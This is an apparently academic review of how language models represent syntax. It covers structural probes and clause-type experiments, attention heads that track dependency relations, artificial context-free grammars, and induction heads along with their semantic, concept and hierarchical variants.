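The main verbs also differ in meaning, since people "think" facts but "expect" events. As a control, Chen and Chin used "expect" in both the finite question ("What did she expect he ate?") and the infinitival one ("What did she expect him to eat?"). The embedded subject and verb were further apart in the infinitival version in all 13 models, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39, so the choice of main verb cannot explain the whole difference between finite and infinitival clauses. But "expect" has no bare version, so this control cannot test the reversal around a shared baseline. Against the original bare questions, the finite effect for "expect" was slightly positive in four of the models.

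Phase theory describes which grammatical operations are possible, not distances between vectors, so it does not predict the reversal by itself. Chen and Chin add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar hidden states. In an infinitival clause, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", and no full clause encloses both, so they should be further apart. In a finite clause, the same boundary separates "he" from "ate", but a full clause encloses both. The distance shrinks only if the shared clause reduces it more than the boundary increases it, and the theory does not determine which effect is stronger. Chen and Chin present the reversal as their main finding and the phase-based explanation as one possible account.

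### Whether the dependency distance is constant

The design works only if the probe was trained to give the embedded subject and verb the same distance in all three conditions. Chen and Chin checked this with spaCy, an automatic parser, which put a constant distance between them in 98.8% of the triples. In the tree they intended, "him" is the subject of "eat" and one link away from it.

The official annotation rules are different. Universal Dependencies' *xcomp* guideline gives the example "We expect them to change their minds", in which "them" is the object of "expect" and "change" attaches to "expect" separately. "Them" and "change" are therefore two links apart. The rule also applies to bare clauses. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for GUM, an English treebank, show "let it go" with "it" attached to "let", and "let" is one of the four main verbs in the bare condition. The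 dependency trees in Kennedy's study of embedded clauses treat "him" the same way. If the treebank behind Chen and Chin's probe follows the guideline, the training target was not constant:

| Word pair | Bare | Infinitival | Finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| him/he – eat/ate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| what – him/he | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In that case, an ordinary dependency probe should place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". The extra distance in infinitival clauses could also come from the intervening "to", since probe distances tend to grow with linear distance. Together, these effects would produce the reversal without any phases. The control with "expect" does not exclude this explanation, because its two versions also differ in the annotation and the extra word.

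The effect on "what" and the embedded subject is harder to explain this way. The two words are equally far apart in the string in all three conditions, and the finite question has the shortest path under the official rules, yet its probe distance is the longest. This seems to be better evidence than the reversal for information that dependency trees leave out, although not necessarily for phases. For example, a model might place "what" closer to "him" because both words are objects, while "he" is a subject.

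Researchers could determine whether the finite effect comes from the annotation by retraining the probe on trees that attach "him" to "eat" in all three conditions. The effect would disappear if the annotation caused it.

### Patching the main verb

Chen and Chin also used activation patching to test whether the main verb causes the differences. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and, in the earliest layers, replaced the hidden state at "expect" with that of a verb like "think" from a finite question. They then measured the probe distances in later layers. The words of the sentence stayed the same, so word order, the extra "to" and the form of the embedded verb could not explain any change.

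If the model now treated the embedded clause as finite, "what" and "him" should move apart and "him" and "eat" should move together. Patching an infinitival verb into a finite question should do the reverse. All four changes were in the predicted direction in 8 of 13 models, typically by 0.2 to 0.6. Replacing a main verb with another of the same type had smaller effects, with no consistent direction.

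The following changes are for finite verbs patched into infinitival questions, in two models that fit the prediction and the five that do not:

| Model | what – him (predicted to rise) | him – eat (predicted to fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.19 | −0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.43 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.22 | +0.34 |
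| Qwen3-4B | +0.57 | +0.35 |

In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, both distances fell, and both rose when the patch was reversed. This matches the official dependency trees, in which both paths are one link shorter in a finite question. In the other three exceptions, "him" and "eat" moved apart instead of together, although these models matched the prediction when an infinitival verb replaced a finite one. Chen and Chin take the result for Qwen3-4B as a sign that its reversal depends more on sentence length or other surface features than on phases. They have no general explanation for why particular models depart from the prediction.

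The eight successes are stronger evidence than the original reversal. A model that only added distance for extra structure could not move one pair apart and the other together, and neither could one that followed the official dependency trees. One weakness of the experiment is that Chen and Chin report, for each pair, the largest significant change in a band of three layers, which brings back some of the selection they avoid elsewhere.

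The patch also works best at layer 1, where a hidden state still mostly encodes the word itself. Replacing it there is close to replacing the word, which would give "What did she think him to eat?" Some of the change may be a response to this ungrammaticality, which swapping verbs of the same type does not control for. But ungrammaticality alone would not obviously explain why the two pairs move in opposite directions, or why those directions reverse when the patch is reversed.

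All the sentences in these studies are English, and the contrast between the three clause types depends on English verb classes and on pairs like "him" and "he". Chen and Chin suggest testing languages that mark phases more openly, such as those where a finite verb moves to the front part of the clause. They also leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on this structure. Their patch changed the distances between later hidden states, but they did not measure whether it changed the words a model predicts.

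## Attention heads that follow syntactic relations

The distance between two words' hidden states does not show how information moved between them. Only attention heads carry information between words, so if some heads consistently attend along the links of the dependency tree, the model may be moving information according to syntactic relations. Researchers can check this without training a probe by reading the attention weights directly.

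### Scoring an attention head against a tree

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each attention head as a ready-made classifier. For each word, they found the other word it attended to most and counted how often that was its syntactic head (called its parent in many papers, to avoid confusion with attention heads). They also scored the opposite direction, from parent to dependent. When a word was split into several tokens, they summed the attention to those tokens and averaged the attention from them.

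A high score means little by itself, because some relations nearly always span the same distance. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset, using whichever offset works best for the relation. Here is how a head with invented preferences would compare with the rule "pick the next word":

| Word | Parent | Attention head's top choice | Next word |
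|---|---|---|---|
| The | mouse | mouse | mouse |
| mouse | moves | moves | by |
| by | cat | the | the |
| the | cat | cat | cat |
| cat | mouse | moves | moves |

The attention head finds three of the five parents and the rule finds two. Both find the parents of the two articles, so this sentence is no evidence that the head tracks determiners. "The big mouse" would be a better test, because the word after "the" is an adjective. The subject does distinguish the head from the rule, since only the head finds its parent, "moves", which is four words away from "mouse".

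In a left-to-right model, "mouse" cannot attend to the later word "moves", so a head could follow this link only from the verb back to the subject. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) scores a pair of words by the larger of the two attention weights between them, so the score can capture a link in either direction. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) adapts the method to two families of left-to-right models, GPT-2 and Pythia.

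### Specialized heads in BERT

Clark and colleagues scored all 144 heads of BERT-base on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. These are some of their results, where "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8:

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
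| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads clearly do more than attend to a fixed position. In one sentence, the possessive head attends from "its" to "plant" across five other tokens. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) cites this head as evidence that language models handle parts of grammar in a nearly rule-like way. But her definition of such behavior requires a component to be causally involved in the processing, and Clark and colleagues only observed where the head attended.

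No head tracks the whole tree. The best one overall scores only eight points higher than always choosing the next word. The score for the subject relation, which verb agreement depends on, is also among the lower ones. Calling the heads "specialized" is imprecise, because head 4-10 has the best score for four relations, including adjectives and ordinary auxiliaries. In all four, the dependent usually comes shortly before its parent, so the head may simply connect modifiers to the next noun or verb.

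To measure what the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all of them. The probability that word *i* is the parent of word *j* is

p(*i* | *j*) ∝ exp( Σₖ *w*ₖ *a*ᵏᵢⱼ + *u*ₖ *a*ᵏⱼᵢ )

where *a*ᵏᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j* in head *k*, and *w*ₖ and *u*ₖ are the trained parameters, two for each head. This probe found the correct parent for 61% of words. When they let the parameters depend on the two words, using word vectors without context, the score rose to 77%. The probe could then rely on the determiner head for "the" and "cat", and on other heads for other pairs.

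A small network that used only the word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%, so adding BERT's attention raised the score by 19 points to 77%. Clark and colleagues note that this is close to the structural probe's score of about 80%, and suggest that the hidden states contain little more syntax than the attention weights. The comparison is rough, because the structural probe reads only one layer and its score ignores the direction of each dependency. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes another probe that takes the weights of every head for a pair of words. It reached 85.8% on a two-way classification and 71.9% on one with several classes.

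Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. They used Universal Dependencies trees and ignored the direction of links:

| Relation | BERT-large, best head (%) | RoBERTa-large, best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
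| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

The gains over the baseline are large for objects and subjects but very small for adjectives and adverbs. The adjective score of 84% is high, but the baseline is nearly as high.

Htut and colleagues also built a complete tree from each head's weights by finding the spanning tree with the highest total weight. Although they gave the algorithm the true root of each sentence, the trees were hardly better than a chain joining each word to the next. Fine-tuning BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical barely changed the results.

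After further training on a task about meaning, BERT appeared to improve on clausal subjects (as in "What she said surprised me"), from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every score reported for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had only 27 examples, so the gain would be four examples. With so few examples, the best of 384 heads can also score well by luck. An untrained BERT reached 22.2% on this relation, compared with 11% to 17% on the four relations in the table.

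Clear attention patterns are not a reliable sign of grammatical ability. RoBERTa-large scored lower than BERT-large on 14 of the 15 relations that Htut and colleagues report, yet it had the best BLiMP results of all the models with complete scores in the review by Graichen and colleagues.

### Syntactic attention during training

If syntactic heads help a model learn grammar, they should appear before its grammatical ability, and preventing them from forming should impair that ability. Chen and colleagues tested both predictions by training BERT-base from scratch. At regular intervals during training, they picked the best head for each syntactic relation and measured the share of words whose parent these heads identified.

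This share rose abruptly during a steep fall in the training loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP jumped shortly afterward. The same order appeared in all three training runs. Aoyama and Wilcox also found a sudden rise in syntactic attention, followed by better BLiMP scores, in left-to-right models.

The order alone does not show that one development caused the other. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

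L = L_MLM + λ Σ ( max *a*ᵢⱼ + max *a*ⱼᵢ )

Here L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting masked words, the sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser links, and each maximum is taken over all heads and layers. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss (lower is better) | Language understanding (GLUE) | BLiMP accuracy |
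|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar, although they add that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of it. Chance on BLiMP is 0.50, so the suppressed model still kept 17 of the normal model's 24 points above chance. One possibility is that the subject's number reaches the verb indirectly, through a word in between that already encodes it.

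Rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss much more than suppressing it did, but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged (second row of the table). This suggests that suppression did not simply make BERT worse in every respect. But linked words also tend to be close together and related in meaning, so the penalty blocks more than syntax. A better control would penalize attention between unlinked words that are equally far apart.

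Chen and colleagues found that rewarding the model for syntactic attention did not improve its accuracy on BLiMP. Across 25 versions of BERT with different random starting weights, the strength of syntactic attention also did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold, since the rewarded model's BLiMP accuracy jumped before its syntactic attention had stopped rising.

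Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, perhaps because it first learned other useful patterns, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, when a suppressed model is in the middle of its own sudden improvement, gave the worst results. After longer suppression, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never occurred.

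The training text affects which heads develop. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English Wikipedia. In natural English, function words such as "the" and "by" are frequent, appear with particular kinds of phrase, and stand at phrase boundaries. Models trained on text with all three properties developed heads specialized for function words. This may help explain why determiners are among the easiest relations for attention heads to follow.

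### Artificial languages with a known hierarchy

The trees that researchers use to score heads on English depend on the annotators' conventions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing their own languages. They used context-free grammars, whose rules replace one symbol with several others. In their main grammars, generation starts from a single root symbol, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three from the next level down. After six rounds, the result is a string of up to 729 characters. The hardest grammar has only three symbols per level, including the bottom level, where the symbols are the characters 1, 2 and 3 that the model reads. The same short sequence can therefore come from different symbols, and nearby characters often don't show where a constituent ends.

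They trained models the size of GPT-2 small on these strings, without showing them the trees. A linear probe then predicted which constituent each character belonged to at each level. The probe combined hidden states from the whole string, using weights that depended only on position. For the hardest grammar, its accuracy was 93% to 100%, depending on the level, on a GPT with relative position information, compared with 45% to 71% on an untrained model.

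The probe could identify a constituent using only the hidden states at its last character and the neighboring positions. A left-to-right model should store the constituent's identity there, because the text before that point often doesn't determine what the constituent will be.

Allen-Zhu and Li then examined the attention weights. Most of the variation depended on the distance between characters, so they subtracted each head's average weight at each distance. The remaining attention was strongest between characters that end constituents, especially when the constituents were adjacent.

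This pattern resembles dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones and combining them. A parser of this kind keeps a table in which DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) is true if the words from *i* + 1 to *j* can form a phrase of type *a*. For the example sentence, it could proceed as follows:

1. "The mouse" is a noun phrase, so DP(0, 2, noun phrase) is true.
2. "By the cat" is a prepositional phrase, so DP(2, 5, prepositional phrase) is true.
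3. A noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase can form a larger noun phrase, so DP(0, 5, noun phrase) is true.

If a transformer stored each result at the last word of the phrase, it would store the first at "mouse" and the second at "cat". To combine them, a head at "cat" would have to read from "mouse", the end of the adjacent phrase. The models trained on artificial strings do store results at the ends of constituents, and their heads attend between adjacent ends. Predicting the next character requires a second table, which lists the symbols that can follow each prefix. Filling in this table also involves reading from earlier boundaries.

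Allen-Zhu and Li do not identify a specific algorithm, because the same dynamic program can be carried out in exponentially many ways. Dynamic-programming parsers are also distinctive in storing every phrase that could cover a stretch of text, including those that do not fit into the final tree. The probes tested only for constituents of the true tree, so they cannot show whether the model keeps track of the alternatives.

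Their own control models raise a further doubt. In one, attention depended only on the distance between characters. In another, each head took a plain average over a fixed number of preceding characters. Neither could choose to attend to a boundary. The results for the hardest grammar were as follows:

| Model | Divergence from the true next-character probabilities | Largest constituents below the root decoded (%) |
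|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 85.9 |
| GPT with relative positions | 0.00043 | 93.5 |
| Attention by distance only | 0.00093 | 93.9 |
| Fixed averages | 0.00112 | 93.5 |
| Untrained GPT | not reported | 68.6 |

The models with fixed attention made less accurate predictions than the one with relative positions, so attention that responds to the text helps. But the fixed-attention models encoded the hierarchy equally well in their hidden states, and they outperformed the original GPT-2 design. A model can evidently build decodable representations of constituents without directing attention to their boundaries.

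These experiments show that training on next-token prediction alone can lead a transformer to encode deeply nested constituents linearly, so a model trained on natural language might do the same. Having to group words into classes is not an obstacle, since models also learned grammars in which each character stood for a group of words, and they gave words in the same group similar vectors. But English may not require the same method. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank as too easy, because its sentences averaged 28 tokens and a GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. That grammar has little local ambiguity, so a model might do well using much simpler cues.

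The results also suggest that findings from BERT may not generalize to other models. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was as good as the GPT models at the lowest levels of the hardest grammar, but it identified only 77.5% of the largest constituents below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a masked character from perhaps 20 characters around it, without parsing the whole string. Much of the work on syntactic heads used models trained to fill in masked tokens.

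In English, attention between phrase boundaries is also hard to distinguish from attention along dependency links. In "the mouse by the cat", the last word of each phrase is also its main noun, so a head that connected the ends of adjacent phrases would link "cat" to "mouse", as the dependency tree does. Researchers could separate the two by using phrases whose main noun is not at the end. In "the mouse by the cat near the fox", if both prepositional phrases describe the mouse, "fox" depends on "mouse" but the adjacent phrase ends at "cat".

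### What attention weights leave open

A word can be a head's top choice and still receive almost no attention, because the scoring method ignores the marker that separates segments of text. If "cat" gave the marker 97% of its attention and "mouse" 2%, "mouse" would still count as the top choice for "cat". Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to this marker. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when the head's function does not apply. In the direct-object head, for example, most words that are not nouns attend to it. They also found that small changes in attention to the marker hardly affect BERT's predictions.

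Even a high attention weight shows only which token a head reads from. It doesn't show what information the head copies or whether later layers use it. Clark and colleagues discuss earlier work in which researchers changed attention weights substantially without altering a model's predictions. They reply that they want to find out what a model has learned, so a head that tracks a syntactic relation is of interest even if the model doesn't always use it. This is a fair defense of the finding, but it means they can't claim that the head explains the model's grammatical behavior.

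Above the first layer, heads read from hidden states that already combine information from several words. By layer 8, the hidden state at "cat" may contain information that earlier heads copied from "mouse". A head that attends from "moves" to "cat" could then be retrieving the number of the true subject, even though the scoring method would record an error. A head can also attend to "mouse" and pick up information about "cat". Chen and colleagues therefore caution that raw attention weights do not reliably show how information flows.

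In a left-to-right model, attention from a verb back to its subject comes too late to affect the verb's form, because the model has already chosen that form at the previous word. In "The mouse that sleeps often moves", a head at "often" would help by reading from "mouse". The syntax tree has no direct link between these two words, so a head that did exactly what agreement requires would score badly when judged against the tree.

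Syntactic processing may also be spread over many components. All of BERT's heads together identified 61% of parents, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. The degree of concentration may depend on the model. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used activation patching to study translation. It found one head with a strong influence on output syntax in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse, but a more distributed mechanism in mGPT. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units most responsive to agreement are mainly in the feed-forward networks, while those for several longer-distance relations are mainly in attention. Attention still has to pass along the subject's number, but much of the later processing may happen where attention weights cannot show it.

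## Induction heads and how far they track hierarchy

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a pattern it has already seen. Researchers have established where these heads attend, what they copy and whether the model relies on them, at least in small models. Later studies looked for heads that do something similar with grammatically related words, whole words or nested patterns, which would bring the mechanism closer to syntax.

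### The two-head circuit

Suppose that a text begins "The cat sleeps. The cat" and the model has to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered in 2021 that small transformers can do this with two attention heads in different layers. Following the description by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the circuit works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The hidden state at "sleeps" now carries a mark that means "preceded by *cat*".
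2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query from the current token. This query matches the mark at "sleeps", so the head attends there.
3. The head copies "sleeps" into the hidden state at the second "cat", which raises the probability of "sleeps" as the next token.

Before the first step, the hidden state at "sleeps" contains nothing about "cat", so a query for "cat" would have nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the circuit needs two attention layers. The circuit also works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, which makes it more general than a stored table of common word pairs.

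### How researchers find induction heads

The standard test uses a block of *n* random tokens, repeated once. Grammar, meaning and memorized text are of no help in predicting the second copy, so a model can do it only by copying from the first. With *n* = 4, the sequence might be "cup seven blue of cup seven blue of". At position 6, the second "seven", an induction head should attend to "blue" at position 3, which is 6 − 4 + 1. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the correct position over the whole second copy:

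PS = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*t*, *t* − *n* + 1), for *t* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Here *a*(*t*, *s*) is the attention weight from position *t* to position *s*. A head that always put all its attention on the correct token would score 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses blocks of 50 tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the average score of the top 2% of heads during training.

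Researchers next check what the head copies. They convert its output directly into token scores with the model's final output matrix, then compare the boost for the correct token with the boosts for the other tokens in the sequence. This measures only the head's direct effect on the output and misses effects that pass through later layers. Aoyama and colleagues found that this measure correlated highly with the prefix-matching score.

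Finally, researchers ablate the highest-scoring heads and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. For large models, they describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

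The two-head account may also be too simple for large models. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, points out that researchers had not managed to break induction down into such a circuit in models with many layers. Luick repeated a block of 64 random tokens, shrank the input vector of one token by 5%, and measured how much the hidden states at later positions changed. If the model uses induction, a change to "blue" in the first copy should affect the hidden states at the second "seven", 63 tokens later, where the model uses the earlier "blue" to predict the next token.

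In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest response was 64 tokens later, at the second "blue" itself. This peak moved to the expected position mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26. Attention layers and feed-forward networks contributed almost equally to the response, so induction in this model involves more than a pair of attention heads. GPT-2-XL showed a similarly smooth transition, while the response in Llama-3.2-3B switched back and forth several times in the early layers.

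### Where the basic head fails

A basic induction head cannot find the subject of "The mouse by the cat moves". When the model reaches "cat", the text contains no earlier "cat" whose successor the head could copy. Even if it did, that successor would give no information about "mouse".

When a text repeats words, an induction head can favor an ungrammatical verb. After "The cats move. The mouse by the cats", an induction head at the second "cats" would attend to "move" and raise its probability, although the correct form is "moves". For the model to predict "moves", other components must outweigh the induction head.

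A model can also develop induction heads without any hierarchy in its training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small GPT-2 models on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it, apart from repetitions they built in. They varied how often a token recurred and how often the same successor followed it again. When 10% of the tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the successor was the same at least 30% of the time. When the successor was the same only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. In a further experiment, grouping tokens into categories, roughly like parts of speech, made a difference only when there was barely enough repetition for induction heads to form.

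Exact wording also seems to matter in ordinary sentences. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines texts that repeat an item in a list of alternatives. Induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended selectively to the repeated item, most strongly when the wording of the two passages matched.

Olsson and colleagues propose that large models also contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which match tokens that are similar but not identical. After an earlier pair A\*B\*, such a head would respond to a token A that resembles A\* by raising the probability of a token B that resembles B\*. If words could count as similar because they have the same grammatical role, fuzzy induction could extend a mechanism for repeating sequences to syntactic patterns.

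They also suggest that these induction heads account for most in-context learning, but later work attributes part of it to different heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs help a model carry out the task shown by the examples in a prompt. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Aoyama and colleagues cite this study as evidence that learning a task from a few examples depends on the function-vector heads. So if a model does use a fuzzy match over grammatical roles, the heads that perform it may not be those with the highest prefix-matching scores.

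### Heads that promote a grammatically related word

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and promote a related word. They studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, using paragraphs from a test set of 1,000 samples. They used an automatic parser to identify syntactic links for subjects, objects and modifiers.

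Their relation index measures how strongly a head favors a related word over other earlier tokens. Suppose that in "The cat chases the mouse and", a head at "and" attends mainly to "chases". The head qualifies if "chases" receives more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. The researchers then turn the head's output into probabilities for the tokens that have already occurred, and count any amount above the average as a boost. The relation index is the related word's share of the total boost. If, with invented numbers, the boost is 0.03 for "mouse", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.02 for "the", the index for the object relation is 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3.

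The highest values for subjects and objects were close to 0.3, and those for modifiers were a little lower. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with the tenth token in the text, all values fell below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, and more did for subjects.

The baseline shows that these heads do not promote earlier words at random, but it does not isolate syntax, because the tenth token may be far from the verb and unrelated to it in meaning. A better control would be words that have no syntactic link to the verb but are as close to it, and as related in meaning, as the linked words. The method also detected heads for relations that are not syntactic, such as one entity being part of another.

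The relation index also requires both words to have appeared already, so it measures a tendency to mention a related word again. The heads Ren and colleagues found could help in a text that keeps mentioning the same cat and mouse, but this does not mean they help choose between "moves" and "move" before the verb has appeared.

Ren and colleagues trained a model from scratch and found that the relation index of some heads began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, at about the time the model started to work out the rule behind the examples in a prompt. They infer that the heads play a crucial role in this ability, but they do not test whether the model needs them. Both developments could result from the model's general progress, and ablating the heads would be a more direct test.

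### Heads that copy whole words

If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a basic induction head copies one piece at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) suspected that other heads copy the word as a whole. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, they used activation patching and found heads that copy units larger than a token.

They gave the model a list of random tokens that ended in a word like "waxwing", then repeated the list up to and including "w". In a corrupted version, the first list consisted of different tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They patched each head's original output at the token before the second "w" into the corrupted version, one head at a time. If the probability of "ax" then rose, the head must have carried information about more than the next token, since the next token was "w". They called heads that scored well on this test concept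 induction heads, and used random tokens to identify ordinary token induction heads.

The attention patterns support this distinction. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to the first piece of the word and its concept induction heads attend to the last. When Feucht and colleagues disabled each kind of head in turn, the effects were clearly different:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
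|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly, replacing some words and moving a prepositional phrase in front of the object. Given a short Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

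In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. Llama-2-7B then tended to produce the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. These heads therefore seem to carry a word's meaning separately from its form in any one language.

Grouping tokens into words is a small step towards hierarchy. These heads read from the ends of words, which hints at a link to syntax because models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial languages also stored information about a constituent at its end. But Feucht and colleagues tested only single words and names, so their results do not show that any head treats a phrase such as "the mouse by the cat" as a unit. The paraphrases even suggest that the mechanism is semantic rather than syntactic, since the remaining heads preserved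 the meaning of the sentence better than its word order.

### Patterns nested inside other patterns

Basic induction heads also have trouble with a token that has had several successors, such as "the", which can precede many different nouns in a single text. To study how models choose between the successors, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences with repetition at several levels. They combined linear probes with head tracing, two methods that most research on syntax uses separately.

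A second-order sequence repeats a few chunks in random order. Each chunk contains the same randomly chosen tokens in a different fixed order. With three tokens, the chunks could be *abc*, *bca* and *cba*. The token after *c* is then *a* within *bca* but *b* within *cba*, so a head that attended equally to every token that followed *c* earlier would be of little use for predicting the next one.

A third-order sequence repeats larger chunks, such as *abc–cba–bca*, *bca–abc–cba* and *cba–abc–bca*. In the first two, *abc* is followed by *cba*, while in the third it is followed by *bca*. To predict what follows *abc*, the model must also consider the larger chunk. The main experiments used longer sequences, with 256 tokens at the second order and 512 at the third.

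Saanum and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. The researchers used repeated random tokens to identify the induction heads, then checked whether each head attended to successors from the right type of chunk. In third-order sequences, they counted only the predictable transitions from one small chunk to the next, which depend on the larger chunk.

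Some induction heads in the later layers were adaptive and attended more to the right successors as the sequence went on. Induction heads in the earlier layers were static and spread their attention over successors from all the chunks. Disabling all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of the two smaller models to chance and made the largest model much less accurate, though still above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

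The models need induction heads for this task. But the ablation removed static and adaptive heads together, so it does not show how much the adaptive ones contribute. To measure that, researchers would have to disable only the adaptive heads and compare the result with disabling an equal number of static ones.

**Context-matching heads.** An adaptive head needs information about which chunk it is in. To find the source of this information, Saanum and colleagues trained linear probes on each attention head's output, averaged over a chunk, to predict whether the previous chunk was of the same type as the current one. For second-order chunks, probes on several heads were more than 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was lower for the larger chunks but still well above chance, and it improved with model size. The heads that encoded the larger chunks were always in later layers than those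 that encoded the smaller ones, as one would expect if the model builds the second level from the first.

Saanum and colleagues call these context-matching heads. Because the chunks contain the same tokens in different orders, the probe could not succeed by recognizing only which tokens were present. But its task was easier than identifying the chunk, because a model could tell whether two neighboring chunks match by comparing each token with the one a chunk's length earlier, without representing either chunk as a unit.

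The most informative experiment involved two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Head 13-4 attends from each token to the one before it, like the previous-token head in the basic circuit. Head 14-3, in the next layer, is an induction head. With head 13-4 disabled, head 14-3 still attended mostly to successors, but it almost entirely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. If head 13-4 supplied only the identity of the previous token, disabling it should have made head 14-3 worse at finding successors of any kind.

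Saanum and colleagues attribute this to a chain of previous-token heads. The hidden state at each token may already include information that an earlier layer copied from the token before it, so when head 13-4 copies from the previous token, it also passes on information about tokens further back. Presumably other heads supply the identity of the previous token, which would explain why head 14-3 could still find successors.

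They also disabled all the heads from which the probe could decode a match with more than 85% accuracy. This made the models' predictions much worse and the induction heads much less able to choose the right successor. Disabling the same number of heads that carried little of this information had a much smaller effect. This is weaker evidence about context than the experiment with head 13-4, because the disabled group could include previous-token heads that basic induction also depends on. The results were similar in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

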